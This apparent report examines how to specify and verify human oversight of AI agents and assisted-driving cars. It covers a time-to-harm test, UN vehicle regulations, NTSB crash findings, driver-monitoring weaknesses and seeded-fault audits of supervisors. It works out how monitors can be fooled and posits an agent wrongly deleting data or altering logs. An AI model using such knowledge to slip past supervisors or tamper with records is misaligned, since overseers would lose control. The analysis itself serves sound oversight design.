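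Sterz and colleagues suggest that supervisors who must file a report each time they override the system may let a bad result through because they doubt they could justify stopping it. It seems better to let them pause the system without giving a reason, and to review the pauses together later if there are too many.

The length of a shift matters because self-control runs out. The same paper gives the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, which makes the oversight ineffective however willing the person is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which is based on workshops and research into job design, recommends giving supervisors stimulating tasks and some autonomy. That is hard when the job consists of waiting, though a supervisor could do part of the underlying work between periods of watching.

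Even a well-chosen supervisor will lapse sometimes, so the specification has to include what the system does then. The record should show what the supervisor could see and when they acted. (How to check that they were really watching is the subject of the next section.)

### The time test

A duty to stop a harm is possible to meet only if the supervisor can finish stopping it before the harm is done:

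time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The time to harm runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the moment when it is too late to prevent serious damage. If one person takes turns looking at several systems, most of the detection time may be spent looking at the others. Let *n* be the number of systems, *s* the seconds spent on each look, *r* the time the person needs to recognise the problem, decide and act once they are looking, and *H* the time to harm. In the worst case, the sign appears just after the person has looked away, so the test becomes

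(*n* − 1)*s* + *r* < *H*

Suppose a supervisor watches eight AI agents in turn, looking at each for 30 seconds. Each agent then goes unseen for 7 × 30 = 210 seconds at a time. If the supervisor needs another 12 seconds to understand what is wrong and press "pause", a fault can continue for up to 222 seconds before the agent is paused.

One of the agents deletes a customer database, which takes two seconds. An instruction to be attentive can't help, because even a perfectly attentive supervisor would be looking at another agent seven times out of eight. Watching fewer agents can't help either, because the supervisor needs 12 seconds to stop the deletion even with only one agent on the screen.

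The company has to change the action instead, and there are three ways to do it:

- **Prior approval.** The deletion doesn't start until the supervisor has agreed to it, so the deadline disappears.
- **A delay.** The agent announces the deletion and waits. A wait of more than 220 seconds would be enough here, provided that the pending deletion shows up on the supervisor's screen.
- **An undo.** If the company can restore the database from a backup for 30 days, the time to harm grows from two seconds to 30 days, apart from any damage done while the data is missing.

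Safin and Balta call a related method "write staging". In one of their examples, an agent creates a pending case note, which a caseworker can correct before it becomes part of the official record.

Approvals take time away from watching. If each of the eight agents asks for ten approvals an hour and each request takes 45 seconds to read properly, the supervisor will spend the whole hour reading requests. A company should therefore require approval only for the few actions that it can neither delay nor undo.

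Some harms are slow enough for watching to work. If an agent is sending customers a wrong price and the company could tolerate ten minutes of that, a worst case of 222 seconds is well within the limit. If it could tolerate only two minutes, the supervisor could watch at most four agents, because a fifth would raise the worst case to 132 seconds.

The formula optimistically assumes that the supervisor recognises the problem the first time they see it. If they have a 40 per cent chance of recognising it at each look, they need six looks to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. With eight agents, the sixth look could come more than 23 minutes after the first sign. Six looks may not be enough, because this calculation assumes the looks are independent, and someone who has misread a screen once will probably misread it again.

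An alarm removes the wait between looks, leaving only the 12 seconds, but it works only for failures that the software can detect.

### Level 2 cars under UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has the most detailed timings for people who supervise a car. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. The regulation covers Level 2 systems and applies in the EU and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. It sets requirements for manufacturers, not drivers, so it expresses the driver's duty as things the car must detect and do.

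Under the original text, a car travelling at more than 10 kilometres per hour must take each of these steps no later than the time shown, counted from when the driver's eyes leave the road or their hands leave the wheel:

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request to the driver | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
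| Order to take control at once | 13 seconds | None specified |
| Start of an automatic stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away from the road. A glance back at the road must last at least 200 milliseconds to count, and manufacturers need a way to deal with drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods. If a driver's inattention leads to more than one automatic stop, the system must stay off for the rest of the journey. These rules are useful for deciding what happens when a supervisor lapses, but UNECE concedes that current systems can't directly detect a driver who is thinking about something else.

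The timings don't ensure that a driver notices a hazard in time. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car covers 167 metres in the five seconds before the first request. If a stationary lorry comes into view 200 metres ahead and the car needs about 80 metres to brake, the driver has 3.6 seconds to see it and react. A driver who had just looked away for five seconds would hit it without a warning. After a two-second glance away, the driver would have 1.6 seconds left, which is tight but possible.

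In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2024), Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, argued for a limit of 3.5 seconds or preferably two. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU's separate rules on distraction warnings already use 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, with 1.5 seconds more in exceptional cases. Mütze says the drafters of Regulation 171 simplified this to five seconds in all cases.

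A shorter limit would produce more warnings, and drivers might learn to ignore them. But the five-second limit makes more sense as the point at which the car treats the driver as inattentive. It is hard to defend as a description of safe supervision. Mütze also welcomes much of the regulation, because the older rules required a check only of the driver's hands and allowed them to be off the wheel for a minute before the system switched itself off.

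### The 2026 amendments

A first series of amendments to Regulation 171 has since allowed less input from the driver. Cars may begin manoeuvres such as lane changes by themselves, and manufacturers may leave out the hands-on requests. The amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025).

Governments adopted a second series of amendments in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the main changes. Cars may start manoeuvres by themselves away from motorways and during periods when they don't require hands on the wheel. In return, manufacturers must monitor drivers more closely and report safety-critical events to the authorities. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), drivers may have their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres only on motorways.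 Countries have six months to object to such amendments, so the second series was not yet binding in early December.

The amendments reduce the driver's input but leave the duty to watch unchanged. ETSC objects that this turns drivers into "passive supervisors", a job people are badly suited to, while they remain responsible for everything the car does. It adds that a driver can look straight ahead without being ready to act, as happened on Volvo's test track.

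Some governments had doubts too. Minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) record that Norway's delegate welcomed the better monitoring but thought the new freedoms might bring these systems too close to automated driving. China's delegate asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to fix safety defects in the previous one. This explains the frequent amendments but isn't evidence of safety. The United Kingdom and Japan later said they wanted to pause the work, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026).

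That letter is mainly about Tesla. In 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority provisionally approved Tesla's system through a procedure for technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. The authority expected drivers' hands to be "available to take over the steering wheel" immediately. ETSC asked whether this meant one hand or both, and how the car would respond to a driver holding a phone. Whoever writes the specification has to answer these questions, because otherwise a driver with a coffee in one hand can't tell whether they are complying.

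Tesla has since tightened its driver monitoring under pressure from France, Germany and other countries. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, once among the most vocal critics, will vote for the system on 15 December. A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have given.

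### Level 3 cars under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first up to 60 kilometres per hour and since 2023 up to 130. The user doesn't have to watch the road, so the timings start when the car issues a takeover request, not when the user looks away.

The car must strengthen the request within four seconds, with a vibration or something similar. If the user still hasn't responded, it starts a stopping manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began, and it keeps driving until then. During the stop it normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared, so from 130 kilometres per hour it needs about nine seconds and 160 metres to stop. A severe fault can justify an earlier stop, and if a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the user.

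The car also has to check that the user could respond, so the user may read but not sleep. It must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the user and then issues a takeover request within 15 seconds.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take back control of a car, but not for all. In a simulator experiment published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers take over at their own pace. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading, but the slowest took more than 25 seconds. Steering steadily again takes longer. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to do so.

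Regulation 157 can allow for slow users because the car can stop without them. Most people can meet the user's duty, and if a user misses the deadline, the car stops instead of crashing, although a stationary car on a motorway has its own dangers.

### Lifeguards and drone supervisors

Lifeguards also spend most of their time watching people who don't need them. Many American pools use the 10/20 standard, developed by the safety company Ellis & Associates, which gives a lifeguard 10 seconds to recognise that a swimmer is in trouble and another 20 to reach them. The pool's managers use these times to set the size of each lifeguard's zone. If a lifeguard can't scan a zone in 10 seconds or reach its far corner in 20, the zone is too big and the pool needs another lifeguard.

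This puts the time test into practice. A person without oxygen may suffer brain damage after several minutes, so a 30-second rescue leaves a margin for error, which lifeguards need. In more than 500 trials at American pools in 2001, Ellis & Associates placed a mannequin underwater without warning. Lifeguards took an average of 74 seconds to notice it and met the 10-second limit in only 9 per cent of trials. Setting a strict limit doesn't make people able to meet it, but a limit that leaves a margin is safer than one that uses up all the time available. The US government's model code for pools also limits a watch to 60 minutes without a change of task.

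The US rule for small drones is simpler. Since 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has barred anyone from piloting more than one at a time, or acting as the observer for more than one, unless it grants a waiver. The limit is easy to follow and enforce, but it takes no account of how much watching a particular drone needs. The FAA has granted waivers for light shows, in which one pilot may be in charge of hundreds of drones. Nobody could follow them all by eye, so the shows rely on planned routes, a closed area below and software that brings down a drone that strays.

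In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. An "operations supervisor" would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and "flight coordinators" would oversee the flights and step in when necessary. The proposal would limit a delivery company with the simpler type of authorisation to 100 active drones, but it didn't set a single limit on how many drones one person could oversee. A coordinator overseeing 20 drones could redirect one that was heading for bad weather, but couldn't be relied on to prevent a collision five seconds away. The proposal leaves preventing such collisions mostly to software, which is sensible if the description of the coordinator's duties makes this equally clear.

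### A clause for a car

A duty for the driver of a hands-free Level 2 car on a motorway might read as follows:

A duty to watch could require the driver to supervise the system whenever it is on and do nothing else that needs their eyes or both hands. The driver would watch the road and mirrors, look elsewhere for no more than two seconds at a time, and brake or steer without waiting for a warning if the car drifts out of its lane or doesn't slow for something in its way. The driver's braking and steering would always override the system. After 30 minutes of continuous assistance, the car would give notice and return the steering to the driver for at least five minutes. If the driver looks away for 3.5 seconds, the car would warn them, and if they don't look back, the later steps in UN Regulation 171 would follow at the same intervals as before. The car would record every warning, override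 and automatic stop, and the manufacturer would report serious events to the regulator.

The driver's limit of two seconds is a rule for safe driving. The car's limit is longer, at 3.5 seconds, so that it doesn't warn the driver about a glance that is only slightly too long. The fifth point is the least certain. Breaks helped people in laboratory vigilance tasks, but nobody has shown that five minutes of steering would do the same for a Level 2 driver, and each handover adds a small risk.

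The duty should not cover hazards that an alert driver has too little time to avoid. If the system could suddenly steer into a barrier one second away, and drivers need about a second and a half to react, the driver can't prevent the crash. The manufacturer should be responsible for that risk instead. It could limit how sharply the system can steer, keep the feature off roads where the hazard arises, or pay for the crashes.

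The crashes on Volvo's test track are a harder case, because most of the drivers there did avoid the obstacle. With results like that, it still makes sense to ask drivers to watch, but they should not be counted as the only protection. The manufacturer should have to show that the car is safe enough given that some drivers will fail.

A manufacturer that wants to free the driver from watching altogether has to meet a different standard. It takes over the job of watching and must prove that its system is safe. The UN adopted its first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must demonstrate safety through a safety case and a formal safety management system.

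### A clause for an AI agent

For the company with eight agents, the duty might read:

A company could write the duty so that one named employee supervises up to eight agents and has no target that depends on how quickly they finish. The supervisor must look at each agent at least once every four minutes, and the software pauses any agent that goes unchecked for that long. The screen highlights deletions, payments, messages to outsiders, new access rights and changes to the logs. The supervisor may pause any agent with one click and needn't give a reason. After 30 minutes, a colleague takes over for at least five. The software records what each agent did, what the screen showed and when the supervisor acted. An agent needs prior approval for any action that could cause serious harm within four minutes, unless the company has added a visible five-minute delay or tested a way to undo the action.

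Four minutes is one full round of the eight agents, and slightly more than the 222 seconds the supervisor needs in the worst case. A company with slower staff or more complicated screens would have to measure its own times. Pausing an agent does far less harm than stopping a car on a motorway, so the software can pause one at the first lapse.

The supervisor's duty to catch an action should end whenever the time test fails. The company then carries the risk, because it chose the agent's permissions and can change them. The duty to read approval requests needs a similar limit. If requests arrive faster than one person can read them, the company must reduce their number, add staff or accept the losses from requests that nobody read properly.

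A private user can't add a delay to somebody else's product, so the risk should pass to the provider, at least for actions the user had no practical way to restrict. A sleeping user can't monitor an overnight run either, but they could set a spending limit of, say, $50 before going to bed. The user would then bear any loss up to $50, and the provider would bear the rest if the agent spent more.

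## How can anyone check that the supervisor is watching?

Nobody can measure attention directly, so companies and regulators measure behavior that usually goes with it. Carmakers check where drivers have their hands and eyes, and railways make train drivers press a pedal. They can also stage a harmless failure to see whether the supervisor catches it, as airports do when they show baggage screeners pictures of guns that aren't in the bags.

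### From the steering wheel to the eyes

The simplest driver monitoring system is a torque sensor in the steering column. A hand on the wheel usually turns it slightly, and the sensor detects the force. Tesla's Autopilot used this method in 2016, when a driver died in a crash in Williston, Florida. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip, and the car detected force on the wheel for 25 seconds in total, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The sensor could not detect where the driver was looking.

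Newer cars add a camera that faces the driver, usually with infrared light so that it works in the dark. Software finds the head and eyes, estimates the direction of gaze and assigns it to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the central screen. Each kind of sensor stands in for something that it can't measure:

| Sensor | What it measures | What it stands in for | What it can miss |
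|---|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor | Force on the steering wheel | A hand ready to steer | A weight fixed to the wheel |
| Touch sensor | Contact with the rim | A hand ready to steer | A driver who is reading |
| Head tracking | Direction of the face | Eyes on the road | Eyes that move while the head stays still |
| Eye tracking | Direction of gaze | A driver who notices hazards | A phone held in front of the road, or a wandering mind |

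The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E has a torque sensor and an eye tracker. When its BlueCruise system is driving hands-free, only the eye tracker checks the driver. After five seconds of looking away from the road, the driver gets a message and a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds after the message. A driver who still doesn't look back at the road gets a continuous sound and a vibration, and then the car brakes to about 6 miles per hour or to a stop.

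Ford's camera system doesn't check whether the driver is drowsy or drunk. A separate feature infers drowsiness from how the driver steers, so it doesn't work while BlueCruise is steering.

Some systems also lock the driver out. According to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, persistently inattentive drivers in the Netherlands temporarily lose access to Tesla's system. The prospect of a lockout gives drivers a reason to stay attentive after a warning has dealt with one lapse.

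### The San Antonio crash

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E hit the back of a Honda stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford's driver was using BlueCruise hands-free at about 75 miles per hour and following directions to a charging station. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away, and the Honda's driver died. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication.

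The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had come upon it shortly before and changed lanes in time. The Ford's monitoring system recorded where its driver looked in the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
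| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, in three glances. Each glance restarted the five-second warning timer, because Ford's software reset it after only 0.2 seconds of forward gaze. The system therefore gave no warning during this time, and it classed the driver as attentive with medium to high confidence.

A glance that short is of little use to a supervisor. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, cited by the NTSB, drivers who had just looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard.

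The system had warned the driver twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Each warning meant that the driver had looked away for at least five seconds without a break. Adding the four seconds at the end gives at least 14 seconds of looking away in roughly the last 35. (The NTSB puts the total at 14 to 20 seconds in the last 30, but the first of these long looks began before then.) The driver was looking at the screen again five seconds before impact, which shows that a warning can fail to keep someone's eyes on the road even if it brings them back.

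Ford told investigators that the car hadn't slowed down by itself because, above 65 miles per hour, its adaptive cruise control ignores any vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Ford also didn't expect the emergency brakes of that generation to detect a stationary car at night at such speeds. It described this balance of risks as "consistent with the industry".

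The reasoning is defensible, but it makes spotting stopped vehicles one of the driver's most important jobs. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but it did not specifically mention that at speeds above 65 miles per hour, the cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles.

### The Philadelphia crash and the phone above the wheel

Eight days later, at 3.16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E crashed on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 miles per hour in a work zone with a limit of 45. Both other drivers were killed. One was standing outside, and the other was apparently getting out of the car.

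The monitoring system recorded the Ford's driver as looking through the windscreen for all of the last five seconds and rated the driver as attentive, this time with high confidence. But its camera had also saved one picture, taken two seconds before impact, of the driver holding a dark object resembling a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested what the system would make of this position. They sat a man of similar height in another Mach-E at a Ford facility, and adjusted the seat, the wheel and the man's arms to match the picture. The man then looked at a series of marked points, and the investigators noted how the software classed each look:

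| Where the man looked | How the software classed it |
|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Windscreen, no phone | Windscreen |
| Phone held upright above the wheel | Windscreen |
| Phone held sideways above the wheel | Windscreen |

The camera sat on the steering column and pointed at the driver's face, so it couldn't detect an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. It measured the angle of the driver's eyes correctly, but the phone blocked the driver's view of the road.

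The test, which involved one man in a parked car, shows that someone could read a phone in that position without getting a warning. It can't show what the driver in Philadelphia was looking at, and the police could not download the data from the driver's phone. The driver had received a warning for looking away 26 seconds before the crash.

Alcohol, as well as the phone, could explain why the driver failed to respond. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal standard of 0.08. Speed also mattered, since the Elantra would have been in view for about five seconds at 71 miles per hour and almost eight at the speed limit. A drunk driver can look straight at the road and still react too late, so even a perfect eye tracker might have classed this driver as attentive. The NTSB repeated an earlier call for new cars to detect alcohol impairment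 and limit driving when they find it.

### Recording the crash and reporting it

The investigators got these details partly by luck. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash, and Ford suggested that it had lost power. The Philadelphia module worked but kept only two seconds of data from before the impact, with tiny images from the forward camera. Investigators needed Ford's help and a tool that isn't sold commercially to retrieve the data. Without Ford's help, the police could not even have confirmed that BlueCruise was on.

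Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks afterwards, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. Its cars were already sending data to the company, but the data did not show whether an airbag had gone off.

US carmakers must report serious crashes to NHTSA if partial automation was in use within the previous 30 seconds, but they can report only the crashes they know about. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total, and Ford reported 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars had sent automatically. Differences between carmakers' counts therefore partly reflect how well each one detects its own crashes.

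The public may learn little even from a complete report. Carmakers can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a report as confidential business information, and for years Tesla did so with its written descriptions of crashes. Readers could count the crashes but couldn't find out what the driver or the car had done.

In March 2026 the NTSB, which can recommend changes but not order them, asked NHTSA to set three requirements for cars with partial automation. The cars would have to automatically notify the manufacturer of any crash the manufacturer must report. They would have to record whether the system was available and engaged, what warnings the driver got and which parts had faults. Their driver monitoring would have to add up repeated short glances away, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and warn drivers sooner. NHTSA has already pressed Tesla into a recall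 over weak monitoring, but in 2025 it dropped a plan to propose recording rules for partial automation.

In the European Union, crash recorders in new cars must already log the state of all safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. Such a recorder would have captured both of the San Antonio driver's warnings.

The NTSB asked Ford to make the same improvements to monitoring in its new cars. It also wanted BlueCruise to work only with emergency braking switched on, and to cap how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. But it credited Ford with using an eye tracker and with restricting hands-free driving to suitable motorways. BlueCruise had compared well with other makers' systems in independent ratings, so its faults are probably not unusual.

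### Testing the monitors

Safety organisations test monitoring systems by having someone behave like a distracted driver and checking whether the car responds. Euro NCAP published its current requirements in October 2025. They are stricter than Ford's 2022 design on each of the points that mattered in the two crashes:

| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
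| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | System must detect it |

The recorded data don't show whether Euro NCAP's rules would have prevented the San Antonio crash. Under those rules, the driver's second long look would have triggered a warning at least two seconds sooner. Whether the short glances would have triggered another depends on where the driver looked between the recorded moments. The driver had already gone back to the screen after one warning, so earlier or additional warnings might not have prevented the crash.

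In March 2024, the IIHS published an American test of how well cars monitor their drivers. Its testers check how accurately a car tracks the driver's head and eyes, hold a rectangular block in place of a phone, and try to fool the steering-wheel sensor by attaching a weight. In the first round, 11 of 14 systems received a poor rating and only one received an acceptable rating.

These tests show whether a car detects a particular posture, but not whether drivers who adopt the right posture avoid the hazard. On Volvo's test track, some drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it, and an eye tracker would have classed all of them as attentive.

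### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

In April 2026 the Netherlands became the first EU country to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which has since been renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The approval is a useful test case because RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, relies on driver monitoring to argue that the system is safe.

RDW reasoned that FSD Supervised takes over more of the driving than other systems do, but also monitors the driver continuously and strictly. Its first public explanation concluded that this makes the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". RDW softened the claim after a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* states that the monitoring makes the system "at least as safe" as the others.

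Over more than 18 months, the authority carried out over 1,000 test runs, totalling more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. It used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving and had its own experts check Tesla's statistics. It also compared cars running the system with recent Teslas that didn't have it. It has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly, so problems should come to light sooner.

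But these tests mostly concern the car. To support the argument, RDW would also need to know how often monitored drivers catch the system's mistakes, especially after months of use. It could find out as Volvo did, by surprising experienced users on a test track and counting how many respond. RDW mentions no such experiment in its public explanations. If Tesla's trained staff drove the test cars, the comparison may also make the system look better than it would with customers, who are unlikely to supervise it as well.

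RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands using the system "without any relevant incidents". That is encouraging, but about 15 million miles is far short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. RDW does not define "relevant", and the drivers may have prevented some crashes.

Outsiders can't check the full evidence, because Tesla's application includes commercially sensitive information that RDW may not always disclose. Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council sent RDW nine questions in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). The council asked for evidence that the monitoring works, measurements of how hands-off driving affects reaction times, and the results of any tests at night. It also asked how RDW had assessed overreliance after days, weeks or months of use. RDW did not answer that question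 in its later explanation, and this is the most important gap.

ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that monitoring can reduce drivers' inattention but can't eliminate it. ETSC also objects that a committee of national officials will decide for the whole EU in private. Europe has no counterpart to the NTSB, so probably nobody would investigate a European crash the way the NTSB investigated those in San Antonio and Philadelphia. These are good reasons to publish more of the evidence, but they don't show that Tesla's monitoring is worse than other makers', and the objection to hands-off driving also applies to Ford and BMW.

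The committee may vote on 15 December 2026. It held no vote at two earlier meetings, and the third was postponed by two weeks from 1 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. According to ETSC, approval would also oblige the European Commission to bring the UN rules for such systems into line, so other carmakers could follow.

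Besides tightening its driver monitoring, Tesla has, with RDW's approval, reduced how far the system can exceed the speed limit (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 80 kilometres per hour, the system can now drive at up to 88 instead of 120. At the lower speed, a driver who sees an obstacle 200 metres ahead has about eight seconds before reaching it instead of six, which may help more than a slightly stricter camera. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) reports that the Commission wants further safety changes before approval. France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system's performance on French roads, according to Claims Journal.

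### Pedals on trains

Railways have checked on drivers for much longer than carmakers have. The oldest device is the dead man's pedal, which applies the brakes if the driver's foot comes off it. In January 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. The weight of the driver's legs kept the pedal in position, the train derailed on a curve, and seven people died.

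A vigilance device avoids this problem by requiring a repeated action. On German trains, the driver holds down a pedal and has to release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a light comes on, a warning sounds two and a half seconds later, and the train brakes after another two and a half seconds.

An unconscious driver can't work the pedal, so the device is good at detecting a collapse. Working the pedal is much weaker evidence of attention, because a driver can learn to do it by habit while thinking about something else. The railway requires this small input to check for oversight but, as with approval prompts, people can give the input without overseeing anything. An AI company that made users click "I'm still here" every ten minutes would have the same problem.

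### False guns in real bags

Airports use a method called threat image projection to test whether screeners notice threats. During normal shifts, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, they see a message that the threat was artificial. If they let the bag through, they see a message that they missed it. The airport gets a record of the result either way, and the test puts the passenger in no danger.

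Inserting artificial threats tests whether screeners detect threats, not just whether they look at the monitor. A screener who stares at the monitor while thinking about something else would pass an eye-tracking test but fail this one. The artificial threats also make targets less rare, which should help screeners detect them.

In a 2005 study of such data, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger found that airports have to pool many results before judging an individual screener. They also recommended a large and representative library of images, since some threats are much harder to see than others. Screeners who repeatedly see the same few images may learn to recognise those particular images.

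Projected images test only whether someone recognises a threat on a screen, so a good score covers only part of the job. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and searches by hand.

### Planting faults in an agent's work

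The same method suits AI agents well, because their supervisors already work at a screen and software can intercept an action before it takes effect. (On a public road, a carmaker can't safely make a car drift towards a barrier to see if the driver is awake.) A company could run a test with seeded faults as follows:

1. It collects realistic faults, preferably from its own past failures, such as a payment to the wrong account or a deletion outside the project folder.
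2. Software inserts one into an agent's work at an unpredictable moment and blocks its real effect.
3. The supervisor either flags the fault within the time allowed or doesn't.
4. The software reveals the fault, removes it and records the result, including how long the supervisor took.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands worked this way, but a company that wants to know whether its own supervisors are watching has to test them on their own work.

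Suppose a company tests a supervisor on 200 of an agent's tasks. The company plants faults in 10 of them, and experts have confirmed that the other 190 are clean. The supervisor catches 6 of the 10 faults and wrongly flags 12 of the clean tasks.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planted fault** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Clean** | 12 | 178 | 190 |

The catch rate, *H*, is 6/10, or 60 per cent. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is 12/190, or 6.3 per cent. The measure of sensitivity used for the road-hazard experiments, *d*′, shows how well the supervisor distinguishes faulty work from clean work:

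*d*′ = *z*(0.60) − *z*(0.063) = 0.25 − (−1.53) ≈ 1.8

Someone who flagged tasks at random would score zero. Counting false alarms matters because a supervisor could catch every fault by flagging all 200 tasks without looking at any of them.

So this supervisor has some ability to find faults, but ten faults are too few to measure it precisely. The 95 per cent interval for the catch rate runs from 26 to 88 per cent. If the true rate were 26 per cent, the supervisor would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of catching six or more of the ten faults, and if it were 88 per cent, the same chance of catching six or fewer. The interval for *d*′ is also wide, from about 0.9 to 2.6.

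This uncertainty can affect whether watching is worth its cost. In the earlier example, the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks and each failure costs $50,000. Watching costs $2 per task and saves an average of $5 times the catch rate, so it is worthwhile if the supervisor catches more than 40 per cent of failures. The audit's best estimate is 60 per cent, but the interval extends well below 40. The company also couldn't fairly dismiss someone for a score of 6 out of 10, since a person who normally catches 85 per cent of faults could score that low by chance.

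Planting more faults would narrow the range. If the supervisor caught 60 out of 100, the range would be about 50 to 70 per cent. If a supervisor checks 20 tasks a day and one contains a planted fault, collecting 100 results would take about five months. A company with ten supervisors could get an average for the whole team in two weeks, but not a reliable score for each person.

### What a seeded test can miss

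The audit's 60 per cent may overstate the share of real failures that supervisors catch. One task in 20 had a fault in the audit, but the agent might really fail once in 10,000 tasks, and people catch a smaller share of targets when they are rare. If the company planted faults all year, instead of only during an annual audit, supervisors would always work under the test's conditions, so the score should be a better guide to how they handle real faults.

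Planting faults works as a check only if they look like real ones. A supervisor might learn, for example, that every planted payment goes to the same fictitious supplier. And a library of past failures can't include kinds of failure nobody has seen yet.

If the planted faults are as easy to catch as the real ones, the company can also estimate how many real ones the supervisor missed. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this method for software bugs in the early 1970s. Suppose that over a year the supervisor catches 60 of 100 planted faults and 9 real ones. If the supervisor also caught 60 per cent of the real faults, there were about 15, including about 6 that went unnoticed and would not appear in an ordinary log of interventions.

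Each planted fault takes up the supervisor's time, and one that the software failed to remove would become a real fault. Supervisors may also resent being tricked. Telling them that tests happen, but not when, seems fair and shouldn't spoil the results. The company can test its monitoring software in the same way, but with thousands of faults instead of ten, because fatigue and resentment aren't a concern with software.

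### What activity logs prove

Most companies that use AI agents will have logs long before they have seeded tests. A log can record every approval, how long the supervisor took and which pages they opened. It is better evidence that a supervisor did not check a request than that they did. If a request takes 45 seconds to read, a supervisor who approved it after two seconds can't have read it properly, but one who approved it after 45 seconds may have read it or may have been doing something else.

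The BlueCruise crashes show that a log's summary can be misleading. In both cars, the software had recorded an attentive driver. Investigators found the problem in San Antonio only because the module had also recorded individual glances, and in Philadelphia because it had kept a picture. A company should therefore store the underlying events, such as what was on the screen and when the supervisor clicked, and not just an attention score. Somebody other than the supervisor and the agent should control the record, since either could have a reason to alter it.

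### Gaming the check

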